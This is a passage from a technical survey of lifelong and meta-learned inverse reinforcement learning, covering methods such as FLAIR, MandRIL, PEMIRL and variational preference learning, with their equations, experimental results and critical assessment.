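A new code can't help if the components can't express the task. Mendez and colleagues chose k, the number of components, using their knowledge of the domain. Five components would be enough in Objectworld, one for each outer colour, and four would be enough in Highway, for two lanes and two speeds. In a real household nobody knows the number. Some rewards will be wrong if k is too small, however many demonstrations there are, while a k that is too large lets each task have its own component, so little is shared. A conference reviewer of Mendez and colleagues' paper asked for guidance on choosing k in an unfamiliar domain.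 Ruvolo and Eaton mention an earlier Bayesian method that chooses it automatically, though for supervised learning.

Another reviewer asked what happens when tasks disagree, such as when dropping an object is bad while carrying a tray but right over a rubbish bin. Codes can be negative, so two tasks can give the same component opposite signs, and the Objectworld colours were good in some tasks and bad in others. A harder case is a single task in which dropping is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The features must then distinguish the bin from the floor, because ELIRL only learns weights for the features it receives.

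The same reviewer doubted that people would give 32 or 256 demonstrations for each of dozens of tasks. This objection is stronger. ELIRL was meant to reduce the burden on users, but the main experiments did not vary the number of demonstrations per task, and none of the demonstrations came from people.

### Reusing strategies for new demonstrators

*Fast Lifelong Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues, 2022) applied the lifelong setting to people who perform the same task in different ways. Its method, FLAIR, extends the 2020 model of a shared task reward and individual styles, but doesn't need strategy labels or all the demonstrations at once.

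FLAIR keeps a set of strategies, each with its own reward and policy. When a new demonstration arrives, it first tries to reproduce the demonstration by averaging the actions of existing policies:

action = Σ_j w_j a_j,

where a_j is the action that policy j would take and the weights w_j are non-negative and sum to one. FLAIR tries random sets of weights, runs each mixture, and keeps the one that visits the most similar states. If the similarity passes a threshold, there is no need for a new strategy. Otherwise FLAIR trains a new policy and reward with adversarial IRL, and adds them to its set if they match the demonstration better than the mixture does.

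Mangin and Oudeyer had warned that policies generally can't be combined the way rewards can. If one policy passes an obstacle on the left and another passes it on the right, their average leads straight into it. FLAIR guards against this by running each mixture before accepting it. In table tennis, averaging is more natural, and a mixture of a topspin and a slice looks like a push.

The weights also help to train the rewards. Suppose a demonstration uses strategy j with weight w. FLAIR trains the reward for strategy j so that

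exp(return of this demonstration) = w × exp(return of the demonstration that founded strategy j).

With a weight of one half, the return should be log 2 (0.69) lower than the founding demonstration's. With a weight of zero, it should be as low as possible. This trains each reward to distinguish its own strategy from others. In the pendulum task, this training improved returns by 70% over FLAIR without it.

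Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues tested FLAIR on three simulated control tasks. The returns below come from ten demonstrations, and the last column comes from a separate test with 100.

| Task | Return, adversarial IRL | Return, 2020 model | Return, FLAIR | Strategies from 10 demonstrations | Strategies from 100 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | −173 | −166 | −39 | 6.3 | 17 |
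| Landing a spacecraft | −7,418 | −9,895 | −6,347 | 5.3 | 10 |
| Two-legged walking | −30,637 | −74,166 | −7,064 | 3.3 | 6 |

Finding a mixture took 77% fewer trial runs than training a policy of the same quality with adversarial IRL. The number of strategies also grew much more slowly than the number of demonstrations. But the test suited FLAIR's assumption, because 95 of the 100 demonstrations came from random mixtures of five policies. Even so, FLAIR created 17 strategies for the pendulum.

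In another test, one person taught a robot arm four table tennis strokes, and 28 others then demonstrated their preferred stroke. These 28 participants watched the robot and rated its performance. FLAIR's mixtures scored 66.9 for the task and 96.6 for matching the person's style, compared with 56.6 and 90.0 for policies learned from scratch. This is good evidence that mixing a few strokes can serve many people, but it doesn't test the inferred rewards, because the robot mixed policies it already had.

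FLAIR depends on the order of the demonstrations more than ELIRL does. It doesn't recheck whether a new strategy would explain an old demonstration better, whereas ELIRL revisits old tasks by updating their codes. Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues also warn that FLAIR's rewards may suffer from catastrophic forgetting, which *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines as a loss of performance on old tasks after learning new ones. ELIRL's running totals preserve a summary of every task, but they require the reward to be a weighted sum of fixed features. FLAIR's neural rewards have no such summary and keep changing during adversarial training.

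### Continual learning in 2025 and 2026

Much recent work on robots that learn tasks in sequence keeps policies instead of rewards. *Towards General Purpose Robots at Scale* (2025) describes the standard problem, in which the learner imitates demonstrations of one task at a time, without access to data from the other tasks, and is scored at the end on its average success across all of them. *Dynamic Mixture of Progressive Parameter-Efficient Expert Library for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2025) uses imitation because robot manipulation tasks provide little reward to learn from.

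"Online" IRL often means something narrower than lifelong IRL. The method in *In-Trajectory Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) updates a reward while a single trajectory is in progress, and *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces an online version of maximum entropy IRL with a neural network. Neither is about sharing components between tasks.

*ProgAgent* (Tan, Adineera and Kim, 2026) uses learned rewards across a sequence of tasks. It trains a neural network on expert videos to estimate how far the current image is along the way from the start to the goal. If Φ is this estimate, the reward for a step is γΦ(new image) − Φ(old image). The network also learns to give low, uncertain estimates for the robot's own attempts, which stops it from mistakenly rewarding unfamiliar states.

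The theorem on potential shaping covers shaping added to an existing reward, but Tan and colleagues cite it as a guarantee that this reward, which consists of shaping alone, preserves the optimal policy. If episodes never ended, the shaping terms would cancel and every policy would earn the same total. The reward can guide a robot because episodes do end, which leaves a bonus for the progress the robot has made by the last step.

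On three simulated tasks (pressing a button, opening a door and closing a window), ProgAgent achieved an average success rate of 74.1%, compared with 73.1% for a baseline that retrains on all past data. To prevent forgetting, it replays old experience and penalises changes to policy parameters that mattered for earlier tasks. Without these two measures, average performance fell sharply, although the robot still learned the last task reasonably well. A good reward for each new task was therefore not enough to preserve the policies for old ones. ELIRL avoids this problem by storing rewards and computing a policy when one is needed, but it must plan again each time.

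Reward components have also returned in work on learning from very few demonstrations. *Generalize and Guide* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) decomposes rewards because people can't demonstrate how to pick up mugs of every shape.

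## Meta-learning a starting point for the reward function, from 2018

ELIRL first runs IRL on the new task alone and only then uses its shared components. With only a handful of demonstrations, that first run can go badly wrong. Xu and colleagues used shared knowledge from the start of the search instead. Their method, MandRIL (Meta Reward and Intention Learning), released in 2018 and published in 2019, looks for initial neural network weights from which a few gradient steps on a few demonstrations lead to a good reward function.

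The initial reward doesn't have to be good for any task, since the aim is to learn new tasks quickly rather than to explain the training tasks. In one set of simulated houses, a planner using the initial reward completed 6% of pick-and-place tasks. After MandRIL adjusted the reward to five demonstrations of each task, the planner completed 52%.

### A gradient step inside another

MandRIL builds on model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced in 2017. It splits the demonstrations of each training task into two sets. An inner step starts from the shared parameters θ and uses the first set to adapt them to task i:

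φ_i = θ − α ∇L_i,train(θ),

where α is the step size and L is the loss of maximum entropy IRL, the negative log-probability of the demonstrations. The outer loop then changes θ to minimise the loss of the adapted parameters on the second set, added up over the tasks:

Σ_i L_i,test(φ_i).

Ordinary pre-training would instead minimise the sum of L_i(θ), the loss before any adaptation.

The outer loop's update to θ depends on how φ_i changes with θ. Suppose θ is a commuter's preference for walking over driving, so the probability of walking is p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)). The search starts at θ = 0 with step size α = 2. The commuter walks on three of four recorded mornings, so the inner step gives φ = 0 + 2 × (0.75 − 0.5) = 0.5, which predicts walking on 62% of mornings. If the commuter walked on 80% of the held-out mornings, φ is too low and the outer loop should raise θ.

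Raising θ to 0.1 raises φ only to 0.55. The higher starting value already predicts more walking, so the inner step makes a smaller correction. φ changes with θ at a rate of 1 − αp(1 − p) = 0.5, where p(1 − p) is how sensitive the expected visits are to the reward.

With many states and actions, this sensitivity becomes a matrix. Each entry gives how much the expected visits to one state-action pair change when the reward of another rises. Xu and colleagues show that the matrix equals the covariance of the visit counts over the trajectories the model predicts. When a neural network represents the reward, the outer gradient also includes the second derivatives of the reward with respect to the network's parameters.

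Their formula for the outer gradient keeps only the diagonal of the covariance matrix. For the commuter, this would mean that a higher reward for walking increases the number of walks without reducing the number of drives, whereas the full matrix accounts for both changes. The omission may not matter much in practice, since Reptile, the method that Gleave and Habryka tried, ignores second derivatives altogether.

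### Why a few steps act like a prior

Starting near a good value and stopping early keeps the estimate close to the start, much as a prior would. Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018), in *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes*, showed that the two are exactly equivalent when the loss is quadratic. With one parameter, the loss is

(h/2)(φ − φ̂)²,

plus a constant, where φ̂ is the value that fits the demonstrations best and h is the curvature. Each gradient step multiplies the remaining distance to φ̂ by 1 − αh, which we assume is between 0 and 1. After k steps from θ, the estimate is

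φ_k = φ̂ + (1 − αh)^k (θ − φ̂).

A normal prior with mean θ and variance τ² leads to the same formula, but with 1/(1 + hτ²) in place of (1 − αh)^k. The two estimates are therefore equal when

τ² = ((1 − αh)^(−k) − 1) / h.

In the earlier example of a shared prior, commuter B's readings averaged −0.8, while the shared mean was 1.0. B's four readings, each with variance 4, give a curvature of 1. The table shows gradient descent from the shared mean with a step size of 0.2.

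| Steps | Estimate for B | Variance of the equivalent prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.95 |
| 10 | −0.61 | 8.3 |
| 20 | −0.78 | 86 |

The shared prior in that example had a variance of 1 and gave an estimate of 0.1, so taking three steps has almost the same effect as using that prior. The outer loop corresponds to empirical Bayes, which uses data from many tasks to choose the prior.

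The variance of this prior depends on the new task's data through h, whereas an ordinary prior's variance does not depend on the data. MandRIL also averages the visits over demonstrations, so its curvature does not grow with their number. In the quadratic model, three steps therefore move the estimate the same fraction of the way to φ̂ with twenty demonstrations as with one. A fixed prior would lose influence as the data increased, but here the researcher has to take more steps to reduce the prior's influence.

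For a deep network, the equivalence does not hold because the loss is far from quadratic. Xu and colleagues call the normal prior a coarse approximation in this case and doubt that the adapted weights are the most probable ones under any posterior. Grant and colleagues still describe early stopping as an implicit prior, but without a simple formula for it.

MandRIL's tests suggest that its starting point does more than keep the weights close to it. In the first set of experiments, Xu and colleagues meta-trained with one or three inner steps but took up to 20 on new tasks, and performance kept improving. In the table above, 20 steps almost remove the influence of the starting point. A deep network's starting point also determines which image features the gradient can easily use, and this benefit can last for many steps.

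### SpriteWorld and the simulated houses

The first test used SpriteWorld, a set of navigation tasks in which the reward network takes an 80×80-pixel aerial image as input. Each task places three objects from a collection of 100 on random terrain, which allows 161,700 combinations of objects. One object is the goal and the other two are obstacles. The penalty is 8 for hitting an obstacle, 2 for crossing a grass tile and 1 for crossing a dirt tile.

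Xu and colleagues meta-trained MandRIL on 1,000 tasks and tested it on 32 new ones. For each new task, they gave it demonstrations in one scene, then measured the value difference in another scene with the same objects in different places. A network that had only memorised the demonstrated path would fail.

With fewer than ten demonstrations, MandRIL had a much lower value difference than a network trained from scratch on the new task. Training from scratch caught up at about 20 demonstrations. MandRIL also did best when the test scenes contained objects that were absent from meta-training. Two other networks took the demonstrations as an extra input and learned to adapt without using the IRL gradient. Both did well in the demonstrated scene but usually failed when the objects moved.

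The second test used simulated houses, where the agent had to reach an object or a room (navigation) or fetch an object and take it somewhere else (pick-and-place). The reward network received a first-person panorama with each pixel labelled by object type. Xu and colleagues meta-trained on 1,004 tasks, then gave each method five demonstrations of each new task. The table shows how often the best policy for the inferred reward succeeded.

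| Method | Pick-and-place, known houses | Pick-and-place, unseen houses | Navigation, known houses | Navigation, unseen houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the demonstrated actions | 0.4% | 3.7% | 8.2% | 12.0% |
| IRL after ordinary pre-training | 37.3% | 38.3% | 83.7% | 89.7% |
| IRL from scratch | 42.4% | 48.1% | 87.9% | 89.9% |
| MandRIL before adaptation | 6.0% | 4.3% | 35.3% | 34.6% |
| MandRIL | 52.3% | 56.3% | 90.7% | 91.0% |

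MandRIL's advantage was largest in pick-and-place, where the reward has to change after the agent picks up the object. In navigation, MandRIL beat training from scratch by at most three points. Training from scratch did well there because, even with only five demonstrations, it still uses every view in the house, more than 2,000 images on average.

### When ordinary pre-training hurts

Surprisingly, ordinary pre-training did worse than no pre-training. It reduced pick-and-place success by 5 points in known houses and by 10 in unseen ones. It also increased the value difference in SpriteWorld, where pre-training on a single task had little effect. This negative transfer occurred even though the pre-trained network had seen the same training tasks as MandRIL.

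The one-parameter model can't explain the gap. If every task has the same curvature, ordinary pre-training and MAML lead to the same starting point, the average of the tasks' best values. If the curvatures differ, MAML gives less weight to tasks that the inner steps can learn quickly, but the starting point is still an average.

The more likely cause is the features the network learns. In SpriteWorld, the same object is the goal in some tasks and an obstacle in others. A network that must use one reward for all tasks can do little better than penalize every object slightly, so training does not push it to tell them apart. MandRIL's outer loop favors initial parameters that one demonstration can adapt to reward one object and penalize the others, which requires features that distinguish them.

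If this explanation is right, pre-training should help when the average reward is a reasonable first guess. Later experiments suggest that it does. In *Meta Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Zhu (2024) learned a reward and a set of limits together. In one experiment, a real drone had to fly to a target without hitting obstacles, after 50 training tasks and one demonstration of each new task. The other three experiments used simulated robots with added limits on their movements.

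| Experiment | No pre-training | Ordinary pre-training | Meta-learned start | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, success rate | 62% | 71% | 96% | 100% |
| Swimming robot, reward | 76 | 199 | 323 | 376 |
| Running robot, reward | 61 | 157 | 229 | 264 |
| Walking robot, reward | 145 | 312 | 712 | 752 |

Here ordinary pre-training helped every time, and meta-learning helped more. Negative transfer is therefore a risk of averaged pre-training, but not a general rule.

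The drone experiment also included a method like MandRIL that meta-learned only a reward and couldn't represent the limits. It succeeded in 45% of flights and collided in 33%. The method that could learn limits collided in 16%, even though it had no pre-training.

Liu and Zhu also bounded the error on a new task. If the start is nearly optimal for the training tasks, the extra loss after adaptation is at most a small constant plus a multiple of

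(average distance between the new expert's visits and each training expert's) + (distance between the new expert's visits and the training average).

They measure distance between visits because different rewards can produce the same behaviour. The bound supports the idea that new tasks should resemble the training tasks, but it is loose when the training tasks vary. Suppose half the training commuters always walk and half always drive. A new commuter who always walks matches half of them exactly, yet the average distance remains large because of the drivers. The bound also doesn't establish whether the learned starting point will work better than training from scratch.

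### Replacing the exact planner

MandRIL needs known dynamics and a state space small enough for exact planning. Each outer update solves at least two planning problems per task, one for the initial reward and one for the adapted reward. In SpriteWorld, Xu and colleagues reduced this work by using the true rewards to compute and store the demonstrators' visits, which is possible only in a simulation. MandRIL also needs to know which task each training demonstration belongs to. Yu and colleagues removed this requirement with a method that infers the task without gradient steps.

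Adversarial IRL can use sampled behaviour instead of a planner. In *Meta-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Decision-making Tasks*, Wang, Li and Chan (2021) used it to learn when a simulated car should change lanes and which gap to enter. Their method uses Reptile to learn starting parameters, shared across tasks, for the policy and for the discriminator, which supplies the reward. They update the discriminator 50 times for each policy update so that the policy has a useful reward early on.

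The training tasks were a cautious and a neutral driving style, with 3,000 demonstrations each. The new task was an aggressive style with 5 to 50 demonstrations, and about 10 were enough for good performance. Wang and colleagues then compared the distributions of speed and acceleration with the expert's, using a measure on which 0 would be a perfect match.

| Measure | Meta-learned start | Ordinary pre-training | From scratch |
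|---|---|---|---|
| Highest acceleration | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Lowest acceleration | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Highest speed | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Lowest speed | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

Ordinary pre-training again beat training from scratch. All three driving styles involve merging without crashing, so an average of the first two is a sensible starting point for the third.

This method succeeded where Gleave and Habryka's Reptile trial had failed, probably because adversarial IRL could already learn the individual driving tasks. But the experiment had only two training tasks and one new task, and it tested the policy trained alongside the reward. Glazer and colleagues' experiments showed that such a policy can succeed even when the reward is almost useless for training a new agent. So the results are good evidence that the method speeds up imitation, but weak evidence that it learns better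 rewards.

*In-Trajectory Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also avoids exact planning. It uses the same squared penalty as Gleave and Habryka, but chooses the penalty's centre so that a reward fitted to a single trajectory predicts other trajectories of the same task, rather than centring it on the average of the tasks' estimates.

In one test, a simulated running robot had to hold a target speed, and the learner updated its reward while watching one demonstration. With the penalty, its policy came close to the expert's performance after 40% of the demonstration, compared with more than 90% without the penalty. Target speeds were between 0 and 3 in the 50 training tasks and between 1.5 and 2 in the new tasks, so the test did not require the prior to work outside its training range.

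### Uses and objections in 2026

Meta-training takes substantial resources, so it makes most sense when many new tasks will follow. Liu and Zhang object that it usually requires access to an environment for every training task. Someone may have recordings of robots cleaning many rooms, for example, without being able to recreate the rooms. Their own method needs only the recordings and the new task's environment. It succeeded in 81.2% of trials on average, compared with 11.0% for a meta-IRL method with the same training budget. The meta-IRL method infers a latent variable, so the comparison doesn't test methods that learn a starting point, such as MandRIL.

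The same approach has spread to reward models for language models, which score possible responses to a prompt. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) treat each user as a task. The data are pairs of responses labelled with the user's preference, so the method is closely related to IRL but is not IRL itself. Each user's reward is a weighted sum of two shared functions. The inner step adjusts only the two weights, while the outer loop improves the initial weights and the shared functions.

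The outer loop also gives more weight to users whose preferences remain hard to predict after the inner step. Without this weighting, a starting point that suits most users could lower the average loss but work badly for unusual users.

On a dataset of conversations with 1,287 users, half of them held out of training, the method predicted new users' preferences with 64.9% accuracy. A single reward for everyone gave 64.2%, and learning each user's weights without meta-learning gave 63.1%. With about three conversations per user, learning separate weights therefore beat a single reward only when it began from the meta-learned starting point, and then only slightly. A newer underlying model raised the method's accuracy to 65.2%. Among the 10% of new users whom the original version predicted worst, accuracy was 37.9%, compared with 36.1% without meta-learning.

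## Inferring the task from one demonstration with a latent variable, from 2019

MandRIL adapts the weights of its reward network to each new task. PEMIRL, a method proposed by Yu and colleagues, keeps the weights fixed and changes one of the network's inputs instead. An encoder network reads a demonstration τ and outputs a probability distribution q(m|τ) over a latent context m, a short list of numbers that represents the task the demonstrator is performing. A single reward network f(s,a,m) serves every task. For a robot that pushes a mug to various places, m might come to represent the target position, although neither network is trained with labels for what the numbers mean.

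To infer a new task's reward, PEMIRL passes one demonstration through the encoder, samples a context m̂ from the resulting distribution and uses f(s,a,m̂) as the reward, without updating any weights. The encoder does the same job as the E-step in the clustering methods, which infers each demonstration's missing label. But m can vary continuously, so a goal halfway between two familiar ones can have its own context instead of being assigned to an existing cluster.

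Yu and colleagues assume that each demonstration has a context m drawn from a distribution p(m), and that the demonstrator follows the soft-optimal policy for the reward r(s,a,m) throughout. The learner receives only the recorded states and actions, not the contexts, their distribution or the dynamics, but it can try out actions in a simulator.

### Why the reward can ignore the context

A reward network may not use an extra input it is given. In the earlier town, half the commuters walk on 90% of mornings and half on 10%. If the encoder starts by giving everyone much the same context, the reward network does best with one average reward. Once the reward doesn't depend on m, there is no benefit to the encoder telling the commuters apart, so training can get stuck there.

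PEMIRL avoids this by also maximising the mutual information between the context and the trajectories that the reward produces:

I(m;τ) = E[log p(m|τ) − log p(m)].

This measures how much a trajectory reveals about its context. The exact posterior p(m|τ) is too hard to compute, so Yu and colleagues replace it with the encoder. They also drop log p(m), whose average the networks can't change. That leaves

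L_info = E[log q(m|τ)],

where m comes from the prior and τ from the trajectories that the reward for m makes likely. Apart from the dropped constant, L_info is never larger than the mutual information, so raising it pushes up a lower bound. In effect, the method picks a context, generates behaviour from its reward, and checks whether the encoder can recover the context.

If each demonstration lasts one morning and the reward ignores m, the encoder can do no better than chance at telling the two groups of commuters apart, and L_info is log 0.5 = −0.69. If the reward instead predicts walking on 90% of mornings in one context and 10% in the other, the best encoder raises L_info to 0.9 log 0.9 + 0.1 log 0.1 = −0.33. With ten mornings per demonstration, it raises L_info to −0.002, close to the maximum of zero.

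L_info can also exaggerate differences between tasks. With one-morning demonstrations, adding it to the log-likelihood at full weight would favour a reward that predicts walking on 98% of mornings in one context and 2% in the other, instead of 90% and 10%. Yu and colleagues multiply L_info by 0.1, which would bring the predictions to 92% and 8%. The distortion is smaller with longer demonstrations because the encoder can already distinguish the contexts.

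### Training on unlabelled demonstrations

PEMIRL builds on adversarial IRL, but the policy, reward and discriminator all receive m as an extra input. Each round of training has six steps:

1. Draw two batches of unlabelled demonstrations, and use the encoder to infer a context for each one in the first batch.
2. Run the policy π(a|s,m) in the simulator with these contexts, keeping the context fixed throughout each trajectory.
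3. Update the encoder to recover the contexts from the new trajectories.
4. Update the reward to increase L_info.
5. Update the reward again so that the discriminator better separates the policy's trajectories from the second batch of demonstrations, which have their own inferred contexts.
6. Improve the policy using the discriminator's score.

The contexts from step 1 stand in for draws from the unknown prior. Step 4 is more complicated because changing the reward also changes which trajectories are likely. Its gradient is the average of

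log q(m|τ) × (Σ ∇f along τ − the average of Σ ∇f over trajectories with the same m).

The update therefore raises the reward of trajectories that reveal their context more clearly than others with the same context.

Steps 3 and 4 need trajectories from the maximum entropy distribution. Yu and colleagues proved that a fully trained policy produces this distribution when the dynamics are deterministic. When the dynamics are random, the policy's distribution differs, because the maximum entropy distribution also gives more weight to transitions that happen to lead to high reward.

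They tested the method with random dynamics by adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 cm to every move in a 60 × 100 cm maze. An agent trained on the inferred reward had a return of −17.4, compared with −14.1 without the noise and −30.6 for the best imitation method. Slight randomness did little harm, but the experiment did not cover environments where an action can lead to very different outcomes.

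### Copied policies and new agents

Yu and colleagues first tested the policy that PEMIRL trains alongside the reward. The four simulated tasks were moving a point to a goal in a maze, making a four-legged "ant" robot walk forwards or backwards, sweeping an object to a target, and pushing a mug to a target. They compared PEMIRL with two imitation methods that also infer a context from one demonstration but do not learn a reusable reward. One copies the demonstrated actions, and the other trains its policy against a discriminator.

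| Method | Maze | Ant | Sweeping | Pushing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial IRL, one reward for all tasks | −18.2 | 128 | −152.8 | −51.6 |
| Copying actions, with a context | −6.7 | 219 | −89.0 | −28.1 |
| Adversarial imitation, with a context | −7.7 | 872 | −87.1 | −27.6 |
| PEMIRL | −7.4 | 846 | −74.2 | −27.2 |
| Expert | −5.2 | 969 | −50.9 | −23.4 |

The context clearly helped, since the single reward did much worse in every task. But learning a reward brought little further benefit. PEMIRL beat the better imitation method in sweeping and roughly matched it in the other tasks.

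The results were very different when Yu and colleagues changed the dynamics after the demonstration. They moved the maze's barrier to the other side, so the demonstrated route no longer worked, and disabled two of the ant's legs. They then either used the learned policies directly or trained new agents on the learned rewards.

| Method | Shifted maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| Policy from copying actions | −28.6 | −27.9 |
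| Policy from adversarial imitation | −29.4 | −51.1 |
| PEMIRL's own policy | −28.9 | −46.8 |
| New agent, single adversarial IRL reward | −29.1 | −76.2 |
| New agent, score from adversarial imitation | −29.7 | −38.7 |
| New agent, PEMIRL's reward | −9.0 | 152.6 |
| Expert | −5.4 | 331.2 |

PEMIRL's own policy failed as badly as the imitation methods, even though it used the same encoder as the successful new agent. The improvement therefore came from retraining on the reward. As in Fu and colleagues' single-task experiments, the reward network separates a state-only part from a shaping term, but here both parts also depend on m.

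The maze experiment is stronger evidence than the ant experiment because it had 100 training tasks and 30 test tasks with new goals. The ant experiment had only two tasks in total, so the encoder just had to recognise which way the demonstrator was walking.

In further tests with the shifted maze, removing the mutual-information term reduced the return from −14.1 to −39.2, which is worse than any of the copied policies. The return fell this far even though Yu and colleagues started with an encoder already trained for imitation. The size of the context mattered less. The true context had three numbers, but the return was highest with one (−10.6), followed by three (−14.1) and five (−15.4).

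### Labelled tasks, sub-tasks and skills

Three related methods differ in what they infer and which labels they require. *SMILe* (Seyed Ghasemipour, Gu and Zemel, 2019) used demonstrations sorted by task. *Learning Multi-Task Transferable Rewards via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yoo and Seo, 2022) introduced SEAIRL, which infers a sub-task at every step. *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Tamboli and colleagues, 2023) introduced MH-AIRL, which infers both the overall task and the skill in use at each step.

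| Method | What the latent variables represent | Needs task labels | What the experiments tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEMIRL | One task per demonstration | No | Policies, and new agents trained on the reward |
| SMILe | One task per set of demonstrations | Yes | Policies |
| SEAIRL | A sub-task at each step | No | Policies, including transfer to related scenarios |
| MH-AIRL | One task per demonstration and a skill at each step | No | Policies that receive the task variable |

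SMILe trains the encoder through the discriminator, which receives a context from one task and compares the policy's behaviour with other demonstrations of the same task. The discriminator could easily detect a policy that ignored the context, so the task labels largely serve the same purpose as PEMIRL's mutual-information term. SMILe also reuses old trajectories for each task, which reduces the number of new simulations. A variant given only the demonstrator's states, without the actions, performed about as well.

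In one experiment, a simulated running robot had to hold target speeds between 0.05 and 2.95. With four demonstrations of each training task, SMILe missed the target speed by 0.18 on average, while copying the demonstrated actions missed by 0.93. With 64 demonstrations of each task, recorded in full, copying still missed by 0.34.

Contexts can also carry information about the dynamics. When Seyed Ghasemipour and colleagues varied the physical properties of a walking robot, SMILe had a return of 3,107 after one demonstration, compared with 1,290 for copying. In a third experiment, an ant robot had to classify pairs of vectors by walking to one of two places, and could learn the rule only by combining several demonstrations. SMILe was right 68% of the time, compared with 50% for copying, which is no better than chance.

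However, SMILe is mainly a method for learning policies. Its reward is log D − log(1 − D), where D is an unrestricted classifier. If the policy's stored trajectories matched the demonstrations perfectly, D would be one half and this reward would be zero everywhere, so it couldn't train a new agent.

SEAIRL is designed for demonstrations with several stages, such as gripping a block and then lifting it. It gives each sub-task c a reward r(s,a,c) and adds the shaping term γΦ(s′,c′) − Φ(s,c). The potential Φ is an estimate of empowerment, the maximum mutual information between the action and the next state over all choices of action probabilities. In the original commuter example, empowerment is log 2 at home, because the two actions lead to different places, and zero at the station, because there is only one action. If the dynamics do not depend on the sub-task, the exact empowerment of a state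 is the same for every sub-task, so any differences come from the networks that estimate it.

SEAIRL succeeded in 97% of trials at picking up and placing a block, compared with 82% for the best baseline. On a set of ten robot arm tasks it succeeded in 82%, compared with 46%, and on transfer to related scenarios in 98%, compared with 72%. It brought no improvement for hopping and walking robots, whose movements follow a regular cycle. Yoo and Seo compared it with methods that lacked either a learned reward or a latent variable, so the results support combining the two but do not show whether SEAIRL is better than PEMIRL.

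MH-AIRL gives each demonstration a task variable C and each step a skill Z. A high-level policy chooses the skill and a low-level policy chooses the action. Like PEMIRL, the method maximises the mutual information between C and the trajectory. For the skills, it uses directed information, which measures how much the trajectory so far reveals about the current skill. Training alternates between sampling the missing variables for each demonstration and updating the policies, encoders and discriminator.

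Chen, Tamboli and colleagues tested it on tasks with several stages. For example, the robot arm had to do four kitchen jobs in a set order, and the running robot had to reach half its target speed, stop, and then reach the full target speed.

| Task | Without the task variable | MH-AIRL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running to a target speed in stages | 127 | 293 | 377 |
| Walking with varying body mass | 225 | 358 | 400 |
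| Reaching a goal by way of subgoals | 534 | 1,531 | 1,593 |
| Four kitchen jobs in order | 84 | 353 | 400 |

MH-AIRL also beat PEMIRL, SMILe and a gradient-based imitation method in all four tasks, with the largest margins in the last two. But at test time MH-AIRL received the task variable directly instead of inferring it from a demonstration. The results show that separate skills help a policy with long tasks, but they don't show that the encoder can identify a new task, and they don't test the learned reward.

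### One latent vector per person

The same approach works with pairwise comparisons in place of demonstrations. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduced variational preference learning (VPL), in which an encoder infers a latent vector z from a few of a person's choices between two options. A shared network then gives option s a reward of r(s,z), and the person prefers A to B with probability exp r(A,z) / (exp r(A,z) + exp r(B,z)). The training data must show which choices came from the same person. On language model responses judged by two kinds of simulated user, one valuing helpfulness and the other honesty, VPL predicted 74.8% of choices, compared with 49.8% for a single reward. With four kinds of user, the figures were 61.5% and 53.5%. In simulated control tasks, using VPL to choose the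 questions that would reveal most about z halved the number needed for the same performance. Kim and Kim (2026) found that VPL often ignored z, so in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* they kept the design but changed how the encoder learns.

### When the latent variable carries no information

Kim and Kim tested VPL with larger language models and four kinds of simulated user. In every setting they tried, the encoder gave all users nearly the same latent vector, a failure called posterior collapse. With Llama-3.1-8B, VPL's accuracy was 57.1%, compared with 57.4% for a single reward.

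VPL's training objective contributes to the problem by penalising the difference between each person's latent distribution and a common normal prior. Averaged over people, this penalty is at least as large as the mutual information between z and the person's answers, so it works against the kind of information that PEMIRL's term encourages. But collapse occurred even when the penalty had a weight of only 3 × 10⁻⁷, so there must be other causes. Kim and Kim suggest that noisy answers about long texts are hard to compress into one vector, and that the reward network can fit the data reasonably well from the text alone.

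Their remedy imagines an opposite for each user, who reverses all of the user's choices. A collapsed encoder gives both the same latent vector, so Kim and Kim add a loss that pushes the means of the two latent distributions in opposite directions while keeping the variances similar. They also use a more flexible latent distribution and let the reward network adjust how strongly it relies on z. Together these changes raised accuracy from 57.1% to 62.2%. The remedy doesn't transfer directly to IRL, because a demonstration such as a robot's movements has no obvious opposite, unlike a commuter's choice between walking and driving.

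A latent vector can also distinguish people without improving predictions. In one setting with two kinds of user, 91% of the latent dimensions varied between users, yet accuracy was 62.7%, compared with 62.6% for a single reward. Checking that the encoder separates people is therefore not enough. A better check is whether the reward network predicts a person's choices better with that person's latent vector than with someone else's.

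### Tasks outside the training distribution

An encoder always returns a context, even for a task unlike any in its training data. If it was trained only on commuters who walk or drive, it will encode a cyclist as some mixture of the two, and the reward network has not been trained on what makes a good cycling route. More demonstrations from the cyclist won't help while the weights stay fixed. MandRIL can keep adjusting its weights, but this takes more data.

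PEMIRL's test goals came from the same distribution as its training goals, so its results do not address this problem. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, tested VPL on simulated users whose goals were missing from its training data. Given 30 answers from each new user, VPL correctly predicted about 42% of their other choices in both a driving task and a robot arm task, which is worse than guessing, though the results varied widely between runs. Their own method, which represents each person's reward as a weighted combination of shared directions, correctly predicted between 78% and 100%. They also observed posterior collapse in control tasks with many state variables and long trajectories, so collapse is not limited to language.

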